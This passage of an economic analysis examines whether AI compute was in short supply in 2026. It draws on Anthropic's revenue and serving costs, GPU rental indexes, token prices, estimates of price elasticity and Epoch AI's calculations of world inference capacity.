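Anthropic had planned for strong growth, though less than the tenfold a year that Amodei said its past trend implied. Tenfold growth a year is about 1.8-fold a quarter. Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose more than threefold, from $9 billion to $30 billion, in little more than one quarter.

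According to InterCapital, Amodei told CNBC that the business had grown "80-fold" in the first quarter. InterCapital's own run-rates rule out literal 80-fold growth in one quarter. But a run-rate that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so Amodei was probably describing an annual pace. If so, demand was growing about eight times as fast over a year as the trend he had considered too risky to plan for.

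In May Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, and it later added capacity in Colossus 2. Renting the capacity in both clusters reportedly cost about $15 billion over twelve months. On 6 and 13 May Anthropic raised its limits for subscribers and API customers, and it ended peak-hour metering. If a lack of chips had been holding back sales, revenue should have grown faster afterwards.

The published run-rates give a mixed answer. The dates are approximate, so the monthly figures are too:

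| Period | Rise in run-rate | Growth per month | Dollars added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December to early April | $9 billion to $30 billion | 45% | $7 billion |
| Early April to late May | $30 billion to $47 billion | 30% | $10 billion |
| Late May to July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 20% | $11 billion |
| July to end of October | $65 billion to $80 billion | 6% | $4 billion |

Percentage growth slowed throughout the period, and the new chips made no visible difference. Dollar growth held steady or rose slightly after May. Dollars are arguably the fairer measure, because a given number of chips can handle the same amount of extra work whatever the company's size. But the dollars added each month had also risen before most of the new chips could have had an effect. The late-May run-rate figure came three weeks after the limits changed, and the previous figure came a month earlier,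 so a jump in early May would not be visible.

The SpaceX deal was at least large enough to matter to Anthropic's revenue. At the second quarter's average of $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute, chips costing $15 billion a year would correspond to about $31 billion in annual revenue, compared with the $35 billion rise in Anthropic's run-rate between early April and July. This is only a check on size, since Anthropic may have used many of the chips for research, and SpaceX charged more than the usual rate.

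Much of the extra use after the limits changed would not have added to revenue, since subscribers pay the same monthly fee whatever their allowance. Only the higher API limits would have brought in money immediately.

Subscription revenue grew somewhat faster than usage-based revenue after the limits on subscriptions eased. Subscriptions brought in about $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and $3.7 billion in the third quarter. Usage-based fees came to $13.1 billion in the first half and $26.3 billion in the first nine months, so the third quarter roughly equalled the first half. This is only weak evidence that the limits had held subscription revenue down, because subscriptions also gained a new model.

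A fair before-and-after test needs everything else to stay the same, and a good deal changed between April and July:

- Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, then lost about three weeks of sales of it to an export-control suspension.
- On 15 June it separated automated use from subscription allowances, so some work that a flat fee had covered became paid use.
- It was buying more compute from other suppliers as well. Total compute expense rose by $2.2 billion in the second quarter, and SpaceX's share of that is unknown.
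- OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper rival to Fable.
- Revenue was already growing extremely fast, and some of that growth would have continued under the old limits.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic had projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. Actual revenue for the quarter was 6 percent higher. If Anthropic had already counted on the SpaceX chips when it made the projection, we can't infer their effect from this small difference.

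The episode is much better evidence that a shortage existed than of how large it was. Anthropic rented a whole data centre from a competitor at above the usual rate, which a company with idle chips would have no reason to do, and relaxed its limits immediately afterwards. But the revenue figures alone don't show that a large block of capacity arrived in May.

### Fourteen times the revenue on little more than twice the serving cost

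Anthropic's cost of serving customers is harder to reconcile with a ceiling. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. The cost of producing the tokens it sold was $2.4 billion, up only 135 percent according to Kahn. If serving capacity had capped revenue in any simple way, revenue and this cost would have grown at similar rates.

Reporters' accounts of the filing are not all consistent. Kahn also put research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller total for all compute and infrastructure, which should include research. The $9.7 billion may be Anthropic's entire research budget, including salaries, which would fit easily within operating costs of about $17 billion for the half-year.

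The $2.4 billion figure is better supported. It implies a gross margin of 85 percent, the same margin Palazzolo gives in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. It is also 27 percent of the total compute expense, which fits the estimate in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that less than a third of the compute bill went on serving customers. These numbers are consistent but not independent, because they all come from the same filing.

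With the $9.7 billion set aside, the comparison over a year looks like this:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| Cost of serving customers | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.35-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Revenue per dollar of serving cost | $1.14 | $6.79 | 6-fold |
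| Serving cost as a share of all compute | about 44% | about 27% | |

Efficiency alone probably doesn't explain a sixfold rise in revenue per dollar of serving cost. Li's estimate of capacity to serve AI agents implied that each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If Anthropic matched that, and a unit of computing power cost the same, a factor of about 3.3 would remain unexplained. Fuller use of chips could account for some of it, because a larger company can spread out its peaks and keep a smaller share of its capacity spare. Customers also moved to more expensive models and from flat fees to paying by the token.

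Accounting could also explain part of the rise. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic might record the full price as revenue or only the share it keeps. Futurum Group expected American regulators to look closely at that choice. If Anthropic records the full price and books the cloud company's cut as a selling expense, its revenue per dollar of serving cost looks higher. A company can also make this ratio look higher by classing the cost of serving free users as marketing. Neither choice would produce a sixfold rise over a year unless the company changed its method or its mix of customers shifted a great deal.

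The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers is more relevant to whether Anthropic had to turn customers away. Anthropic's total compute spending rose almost fourfold in a year, but its spending on serving customers only a little more than doubled, so that share fell from about 44 to 27 percent. The later period includes the months when Anthropic was metering use at peak hours. At the earlier share, Anthropic would have spent about $3.9 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, 63 percent more than it did.

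The limits that customers met in March and April were thus partly Anthropic's own decision. It had many more chips than a year earlier and assigned most of the increase to research. This may well have been right, since a developer that stops improving its models soon loses its customers. Some of the chips may also have been unsuitable for serving, or tied up in training runs that would have been expensive to interrupt. But Anthropic could have served more people that spring, at least for a while, without adding chips.

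The lost sales may have been large relative to the chips involved. At $6.79 of revenue per dollar of serving cost, an extra $1.5 billion of serving would have brought in about $10 billion. The true figure would be lower, because the customers waiting for access were probably worth less on average than those already paying by the token. Even so, a small change in the split can move revenue by billions of dollars.

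### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $17.0 billion, after growing by 144 percent in the second. The company had shown investors a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion, or 45 percent growth. The third-quarter rate is still very fast and nearly equals the 48 percent of the last quarter of 2025, whereas the first two quarters of 2026 were unusual.

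Revenue growth slowed much more sharply within the third quarter than is apparent from the quarterly figures. Second-quarter revenue corresponds to an annual rate of $46 billion, and by July the run-rate was 41 percent higher, at $65 billion. Third-quarter revenue corresponds to an annual rate of $68 billion, only 4 percent above the July figure. The 4 percent is rough because Anthropic's definition of run-rate may not match its accounts exactly, but sales can't have risen much between July and September.

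The case for a supply limit rests mainly on what Anthropic paid for compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing as saying that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the quarter, about half of its compute bill. This spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Few companies would buy short-term compute at that expense if they had spare capacity.

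The higher price also makes it hard to tell how much capacity Anthropic gained. Compute expense rose 78 percent, but some of the increase paid for the premium. Suppose that all of the second quarter's compute came at long-term prices and that short-term compute costs p times as much. Capacity then grew by a factor of (4.86 + 5.0/p) / 5.56, with the amounts in billions of dollars:

- If short-term compute costs 25 percent more, capacity grew by about 60 percent.
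- If it costs 50 percent more, capacity grew by about 48 percent, almost exactly as fast as revenue.
- If it costs twice as much, capacity grew by only 33 percent.

Anthropic did not publish the premium. It rented Colossus 1 in May, so the second quarter probably also included some short-term compute, and these figures would then understate the growth in capacity. A supply limit is still possible, but only if the premium was steep or a large number of chips shifted to research.

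The purchases may also reflect an earlier forecast. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in each of the previous two quarters, so it would have been reckless not to order enough compute for a third doubling. If demand then slowed, the company would have had expensive chips and fewer new customers than it expected, which would lower its revenue per dollar of compute. That figure did fall, from $2.08 to $1.72.

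Anthropic's price cuts suggest weaker demand, because a company with more demand than it can serve has little reason to charge less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Growth would have been about 52 percent without them, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. Some of the discounts may have had another purpose, because Anthropic had been offering lower token prices to customers who signed multi-year deals with minimum spending.

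The slowdown was also uneven across customers. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months but only 21 percent in the third quarter, so their share in the first half must have been about 29 percent. If their share was the same in the second quarter alone, revenue from them rose by only about 6 percent in the third quarter, while revenue from everyone else rose by 64 percent. Rounding makes the 6 percent figure uncertain by several points either way.

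A chip shortage would not obviously produce that gap, since large accounts that pay by the token are among the last customers a provider wants to turn away. Price and competition would, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on Claude can afford engineers to test cheaper models and move work to them. Sacra notes that Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Demand for Claude probably did not weaken everywhere, since growth among the other customers was so strong.

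Model quality also fits the timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter because people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and because OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Astra was released only on 3 September, at first to few customers, so it can explain little of what happened in July and August. GPT-5.6 Sol is a more plausible explanation. Cheaper OpenAI models were also doing well. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter in mid-August, while Opus 5 ranked ninth, although OpenRouter carries only a small part of the market and token counts do not measure revenue.

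Mowshowitz also mentioned Fable's data-retention terms, which Anthropic discusses among the risks in its prospectus. A bank or law firm that forbids suppliers to keep its data can't use a model whose terms require it. Such terms would reduce Fable's sales to these customers without affecting Anthropic's other models. No published figure shows how many customers avoided Fable for this reason.

Customers' worries about cost had been growing for months. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations had already cut back because of usage costs. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* described similar complaints from corporations as Claude moved toward usage-based pricing. Any growth Anthropic lost for this reason reflects weaker demand, not a capacity limit.

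Seasonality is the weakest of the explanations. Mowshowitz passes on the suggestion that the third quarter is slow, but Anthropic grew 76 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and only 48 percent in the fourth. People do take holidays in July and August, and one year of figures can't establish or rule out a seasonal pattern in a company growing this fast.

OpenAI's revenue growth sped up just as Anthropic's slowed, although holidays and tight budgets should have affected both companies. OpenAI's revenue rose 18 percent, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra. Its annualised revenue reached $40 billion in July, and by mid-August its run-rate had grown 35 percent since the start of the third quarter.

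Anthropic rationed use most tightly between March and May, when OpenAI was growing slowly. OpenAI's surge came after Anthropic had raised its limits. Competition over price and quality explains this timing better than Anthropic's shortage does, though part of the surge may have come from companies that hit limits in spring and took time to move their software to OpenAI.

Weaker demand for Claude relative to its rivals probably explains more of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue than a lack of chips does. Anthropic kept its temporarily higher weekly allowances until the end of August, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were still as short of capacity as in spring. Its revenue run-rate then rose to $80 billion by the end of October, after the release of Opus 5.5. Some supply limits remained, and subscribers still had restricted access to Fable.

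Anthropic seems to expect capacity to matter again. Its commitments for compute and infrastructure reached $895.4 billion by early November, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. That is roughly 77 percent more than its third-quarter compute expense, which corresponds to about $39 billion a year. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September. The rest will have to come from sales that Anthropic has not yet made or from investors.

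The two companies' July run-rates total $105 billion, the figure You and Bye took as evidence that AI had become much more useful within months. Anthropic's share of that total barely grew over the rest of the summer, although its newest models were better than those it sold in spring. Combined revenue is less affected by customers switching between the two companies, but it still leaves out the Chinese models and in-house systems to which some of Anthropic's customers moved their work.

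## What chip and token prices show about unmet demand

No single company sets the rental price of computer chips, whereas AI companies choose their own rate limits and what to tell investors. If buyers want more chips than exist, some will offer more, and rents should rise. AI developers pay these rents and set their own token prices. Analysts treat both prices as measures of AI demand, but chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026).

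### The rent of an ageing chip

The Nvidia H100, launched in 2022, was the standard chip for AI work for about two years. Customers rent it by the hour from large cloud companies or from smaller specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave. Buyers and sellers negotiate most rents privately, so several firms publish indexes of them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced an index for one-year contracts, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite that combines the survey with prices from clouds and marketplaces. Silicon Data, a price-reporting firm, has an index covering neoclouds and large clouds.

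| Period | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis composite | Silicon Data index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | | |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 | |
| Q3 2024 | $2.15–2.45 | $4.44 | $3.06 (September) |
| Q2 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 | $2.36 (June) |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 | |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 | |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 | |
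| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | | |
| May 2026 | | | $2.64 |
| November 2026 | | | $3.10 |

The first two columns of prices come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, where each range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The Silicon Data readings come from Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025), the unofficial guide *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, and Silicon Data's website.

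The middle of the one-year range fell from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 38 percent in five months, to $2.35. Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) gives a similar path of about $3.00, $1.85 and $2.40, but Apollo, an investment firm, credits SemiAnalysis for its information on rents, so this isn't independent confirmation. Silicon Data's index rose less over the winter but kept rising. By 21 November 2026, an H100 cost slightly more to rent than in September 2024, even though the chip was two years older.

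A rising rent for an old chip suggests unmet demand, because newer chips should push it down. Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does three times as much work as an old one. A buyer who could rent either would pay at most $2 an hour for the old chip. If it rents for $3, buyers probably can't get the new one. The owner has already paid for the old chip, so its rent depends mainly on what users will pay.

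SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, with some renewals running until 2028. In autumn 2025, most observers had expected H100 rents to drop steeply as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, arrived. Shortage partly explains the renewals, but the H100 also remains good value for some training work.

Customers who needed chips immediately paid far more. Amazon's cloud sells spare capacity on a spot market, where prices move with availability. Early in 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour on that market for a single B200, a Blackwell chip. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were also offering more than the current rate to secure chips for later.

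Chips available without a contract had sold out by February, a month before Anthropic began making allowances run out faster at peak hours. Cloud companies had no reason to raise rents to help Anthropic impress investors, so the rents are good evidence against Beck's view that the spring limits were only a signal of future profits.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer models

Tokens had been getting cheaper for years. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, puts the price of a million output tokens at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, at about $60 that year and less than $1.50 two years later. Average prices kept falling in 2026:

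- Companies whose spending passes through Ramp, a corporate card and payments firm, paid 41 percent less per token in early September than in March, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.
- The average price on OpenRouter fell 83 percent between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November (EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026)).
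- Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which weights prices by use, fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens in the week to 21 November.

All three figures depend on what customers buy as well as what sellers charge, so the average price drops when customers move to cheaper models, even if no seller changes a price. Quotas on the best model can also push customers to cheaper ones, so a shortage may even lower the average price.

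List prices for the best models rose for part of the year. Tunguz notes in *There’s not enough AI* that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5, and that Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over successive versions. Dubach (2026) writes in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that a fixed level of ability gets much cheaper each year, but the newest models do not. By autumn OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written digest of a TechCrunch story, says they cut API prices roughly in half.

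The cost of a token depends on how many tokens a chip produces as well as on the chip's rent, so rising rents and falling token prices alone don't justify Phillips's inference that AI costs more to provide than it earns and that the gap is widening. Silicon Data's H100 rent rose 31 percent between June 2025 and November 2026. If each unit of computing power did 1.8 times as much work by the end of that period, as Li's estimate for a single year implies, the chip cost of a token fell by about 27 percent. Providers could then cut prices by a quarter during a chip shortage without losing any margin.

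The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of a finished task. Apollo estimates that AI agents can use 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as a chatbot request. If a token becomes 90 percent cheaper but a task takes 100 times as many, the task costs ten times as much. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents' share of the platform's tokens rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026. Agents reprocess their own earlier work dozens or even hundreds of times. Providers usually charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, so the spread of agents lowers the average price per token even as each task gets more expensive.

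### Fixed prices during a shortage

Many providers offer the same model at several speeds. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, collected the prices of these tiers from a large model router on 31 October 2026:

| Tier | What the customer gets | Median price relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Faster or more reliable service | 2.00 |
| Flex | Slower service, sometimes unavailable at busy times | 0.50 |
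| Batch | Results within a day | 0.50 |

A priority tier at double the price shows that some customers will pay to avoid waiting. But the price ratios between tiers stay the same whether the provider's chips are busy or idle. When the chips are busy, customers in the cheaper tiers face rate limits and queues rather than higher prices. Off-peak prices are rarer, and Zhu cites only one provider that has charged them. Anthropic's peak-hour metering effectively raised the price at busy hours, because the same fee bought less, but no price list showed the increase.

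Zhu calculates what a provider should charge for work that can wait. The most profitable price is midway between the standard price and the full cost of the capacity, which includes what the chips could earn elsewhere. If the standard price is $10, the best price at night is about $5, because the chips would otherwise be idle and the capacity costs almost nothing. This matches the usual discount. If the same capacity could earn $6 elsewhere at noon, the best price is $8. A provider that still charges $5 at noon has to turn customers away because its price doesn't reflect the shortage.

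In Zhu's simulation of a week on 512 chips, flexible prices and better chip allocation raised profit by 7.4 percent compared with the fixed half-price discount. This modest gain may help explain why so few providers use flexible prices.

Fixed prices can hide a shortage even in chip rents. Cloud companies usually set one price for chips without a contract and keep it for months, so in a busy period they run out of chips before they change the price. The SemiAnalysis composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, even though this was one of the tightest periods the market has had. During those months, one-year rents rose 38 percent and chips without a contract sold out.

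However, Zhu also found resellers quoting prices for model access well below the list price. Some customers had evidently bought more than they needed of at least some models.

### How use responds to price

A price rise shows that a market is tight, but estimating unmet demand also requires the price elasticity of demand. The best evidence on that elasticity comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, in which Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure.

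Demirer and colleagues' most credible method for estimating how price affects use compares companies that serve the same model. Simply comparing prices with use would be misleading, because providers can charge more for a popular model. When one provider changes its price from one day to the next and another does not, the difference in use probably reflects price rather than quality. The researchers found short-run elasticities just above 1, meaning that a 10 percent price rise reduces use by slightly more than 10 percent, but they call these estimates preliminary.

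The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower, because a customer who switches between providers of the same model reduces the first provider's usage without changing total AI use. A temporary discount on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how large switching can be. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, but *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that roughly three-quarters of the gain came from rival developers' models and most of the rest from other OpenAI models. The elevenfold increase is therefore much larger than the whole market's response to the lower price.

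Over longer periods customers have time to write new software and find new uses, so the elasticity should be higher, but it is also much harder to measure. Between January and November 2026, paid use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price fell by a factor of 5.8. The elasticity would have been about 2.2 (ln 44 ÷ ln 5.8) if falling prices had caused all the growth, but models also improved and agents spread over those months, and both would have raised use at constant prices.

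The same problem affects the quarterly elasticity that EconoTimes reports for OpenRouter, which fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Customers' habits are unlikely to have changed that fast. More likely, other factors were increasing demand in spring and had weakened by autumn. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39 percent while spending did not rise.

Companies on Ramp followed a similar pattern. Their token use grew 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold, according to *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026). Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending the most because a fairly cheap model now does much of the work.

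Rationing also biases these estimates. If a provider cuts its price while its chips are at capacity, usage can't rise, so customers will appear not to care about price. The bias should be small for open models with many competing providers and larger for a model available only from one company that is short of chips.

### From a rent increase to excess demand

With an assumed elasticity, a price rise becomes an estimate of how much demand would have exceeded supply at the old price. The formula for a market that clears, with ε as the elasticity, can be turned round:

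demand at the old price ÷ supply = (new price ÷ old price)^ε

One-year H100 rents rose from $1.70 to $2.35, a factor of 1.38. Had they stayed at $1.70, the result would have been:

| Assumed elasticity | Demand for every 100 chips available | Share of demand unserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 118 | 15% |
| 1 | 138 | 28% |
| 2 | 191 | 48% |
| 5.5 | 594 | 83% |

A higher assumed elasticity implies a larger shortage. If even a small rise in rent drives away many customers, a 38 percent rise implies that a very large number were driven away. The estimates range from a mild shortage to a severe one depending only on the assumed elasticity, which nobody can yet measure well. The last row uses OpenRouter's second-quarter figure and shows the result of mistaking general growth for a response to price.

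Token elasticities don't apply directly to chips either. If chips make up half the cost of a token, a 38 percent rise in chip rent raises that cost by only 19 percent. An elasticity of 1 for tokens then means roughly one-half for chips, which points to the first row.

The formula also assumes that anyone willing to pay $2.35 could rent a chip in March 2026. Around that time, SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or similar chips and found that half the providers were sold out. So the true excess was probably larger than the formula gives for any given elasticity.

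### Other reasons for rents to rise

Apollo reports that the spot price of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, rose about eightfold between early 2025 and June 2026. Server makers raised prices by more than their memory costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new installations as a result (SemiAnalysis).

Higher memory costs did not directly affect H100s already in service, but their rent rose partly because fewer new chips came online to compete with them. The excess demand at the old rent was real, but some of it came from reduced supply rather than growing demand. This matters when using rents to check AI progress, because expensive memory would have raised them even if the models had not improved.

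Electricity prices explain less of the 65-cent rise. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if power prices had doubled, they would account for less than a quarter of the rise. A lack of power connections matters more because it delays new data centres, which has the same effect as expensive memory.

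Rents also rise when developers want chips for research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of a roughly 30 percent rise in chip rents by May. But Anthropic spent only about 27 percent of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so much of its bidding was for research and training. Start-ups with new investor funding also bid for chips, some before they have customers. The H100's value for training makes its rent especially sensitive to this kind of demand, which may be why rents kept rising in the autumn, after Anthropic's growth had slowed.

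Most chips never reach the open rental market. AI developers rent large clusters for four or five years, and they often renew their H100 contracts when they end. Suppose 90 of every 100 chips are under long contracts. Demand for five more chips would take up half of what is left to rent, so the rent may jump even though the overall shortage is small.

Indexes of such a thin market often disagree. In May 2026 a competing H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to almost the same level. In mid-October, transactions at neoclouds averaged $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure was based on just 36 listings. Prices in China are even harder to observe. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power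 Rental Price Index* (2026) describes scattered deals at undisclosed prices.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in this market, because it sells price data to investors and arranges some rentals itself. In September 2026 its analysts Nanos, Harshe and Kruse wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero". Within about two months there were signs of spare supply. Parekh wrote on 30 November that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out their own servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Silicon Data's H100 index was still at $3.10 on 21 November, so the extra supply either had not yet reached the market for older chips or was too small to lower their rent.

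## Estimates of world capacity and world token demand

High chip rents and tight quotas show that some buyers could not get enough compute, but not whether the world had too few chips. Answering that requires comparing an estimate of how many tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people used. The most detailed attempt is Emberson and Sevilla's, published by Epoch AI in May 2026.

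### What one rack can produce

The estimate assumes that every GB200 and GB300, Nvidia's newest chips at the time, is used to serve Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's index. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips, enough to fill about 48,000 racks of 72. They made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for GPT-5.5 or Claude because developers of closed models reveal little about their designs.

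A standard request in the estimate has an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. The chips process the two parts very differently.

A language model processes the whole prompt at once. At 64 billion operations per token, an 8,000-token prompt needs about 510 trillion operations. A GB200 rack can do 720 quadrillion a second, so this takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates the tokens to one another, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. Moving the model's parameters out of memory also takes about a millisecond, but this happens only once for all the requests in a batch. With more than a few users, computing speed therefore limits how fast the model processes prompts.

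The chips generate the answer one token at a time. For each token, they must read all 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory again, along with the stored data on each user's prompt (the "KV cache"), which averages about 280 megabytes per user. Reading the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds per step, or 868 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. Over the whole answer, reading the cache and doing the arithmetic each take about half a millisecond per user. Memory speed therefore limits generation unless a great many users share the rack.

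Reading strains the processors and writing strains the memory, so a provider can read the next prompts while it writes the current answers. The time for a batch of B users is then whichever of the two totals is larger:

time in milliseconds = max(1.5·B, 869 + 0.5·B)

With 100 users, a batch takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 output tokens a second. With 869 users, a batch takes 1.3 seconds and the rack produces 667,000 a second, which is why its output stops rising at roughly 870 users.

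Because real chips fall short of their specifications, Emberson and Sevilla compared their formulas with 111 test runs from a public SemiAnalysis collection. The runs used Kimi K2.5, a model with the same core design. The formulas fit best when they assumed that chips reached 65 percent of their stated computing speed and 30 percent of their stated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Without these corrections, the formulas overestimated speed in the tests fivefold on average. The error was smaller on faster systems, so the correction for a full rack is also smaller, from roughly 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. This figure is an extrapolation, because even the fastest test systems were much smaller than a full rack.

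Multiplying by the number of racks gives 20 billion output tokens a second for the standard request. That falls to 6 billion for a 25,000-token prompt, which is typical of coding agents, and to 500 million for a 128,000-token prompt.

### Why the prompt matters so much

These figures count only the answers. A chip that spends most of its time reading long prompts produces few output tokens, even when it is fully busy. Adding the prompts back gives the last column below:

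| Prompt length | Output tokens per second | Prompt and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

The 40-fold gap in output between the shortest and longest prompts shrinks to less than threefold when the count includes prompt tokens. The longest requests contain about 14 times as many tokens for each answer, and each token takes about 2.8 times as much work because the model relates it to all the earlier ones. This part of the calculation grows with the square of the prompt's length.

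The lowest capacity estimate is probably too low for coding agents because it treats each request as a new prompt, whereas an agent resends much of the same text many times in a session. A provider that caches its computation from the previous step can avoid reprocessing most of that text.

### How much the world was using

Google is probably the largest producer of tokens. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) put its total at more than 3.2 quadrillion a month, or about 1.2 billion a second. For all providers together, Epoch AI uses the newsletter Exponential View's figure of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

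Emberson and Sevilla conclude that the Blackwell chips (the GB200s and GB300s) could serve all this traffic with a model like Kimi K2.6 if prompts were short or medium. The traffic total of 5 billion is below the capacity of 20 billion or 6 billion for such prompts, though it is ten times the capacity for the longest prompts. But this comparison overstates the load on the chips if, as is likely, the traffic total includes prompts, because the capacity figures exclude them. Measured against the last column of the table, world traffic would have taken up about 3 percent of capacity with short or medium prompts and 8 percent with the longest.

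The estimate shows that the world will face a shortage of computing power if the growth rates hold. It does not prove that the world was already short in May 2026, though there could have been local shortages at particular companies or for particular kinds of work.

Actual spare capacity was also much smaller than 92 or 97 percent, because leading models cost more to run than Kimi K2.6 and developers use many of their chips for research. GPT-5.5's list price was 7.5 times as high as Kimi's, and if OpenAI keeps half of its price as margin, as Emberson and Sevilla guess, each token costs about 3.75 times as much to produce. If only 40 percent of the Blackwell chips served customers, and traffic at busy hours were 1.5 times the average, world traffic would need about 39 percent of the available capacity with short prompts and 109 percent with the longest. The 1.5 is an invented figure, and non-Blackwell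 chips, which provide the other 60 percent of the world's computing power, would also share the load. Still, with these adjustments, capacity would be tight for long coding sessions on the best models.

### Extrapolating from heavy users

To gauge possible demand beyond what providers served, Epoch AI also asked what would happen if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at two large technology companies.

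Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 5 million output tokens and their prompts at Claude Opus 4.7 prices, or 25 million at Kimi K2.6 prices. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day if prompts are 25 times as long as answers. The world has about 30 million software engineers, of whom about 47 percent used AI daily in mid-2025. If each of these 14 million daily users used between 1 million and 25 million output tokens a day, together they would use about 200 million to 4 billion a second.

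The upper end is implausibly high as a measure of demand at current prices because it assumes that every engineer reaches a spending limit every day. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, they would spend more than $1 trillion a year, about ten times the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. The lower end is based on actual use, though at a company that uses AI unusually heavily. Blackwell chips could have served 200 million output tokens a second even with the longest prompts, but not 4 billion.

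### The race between use and capacity

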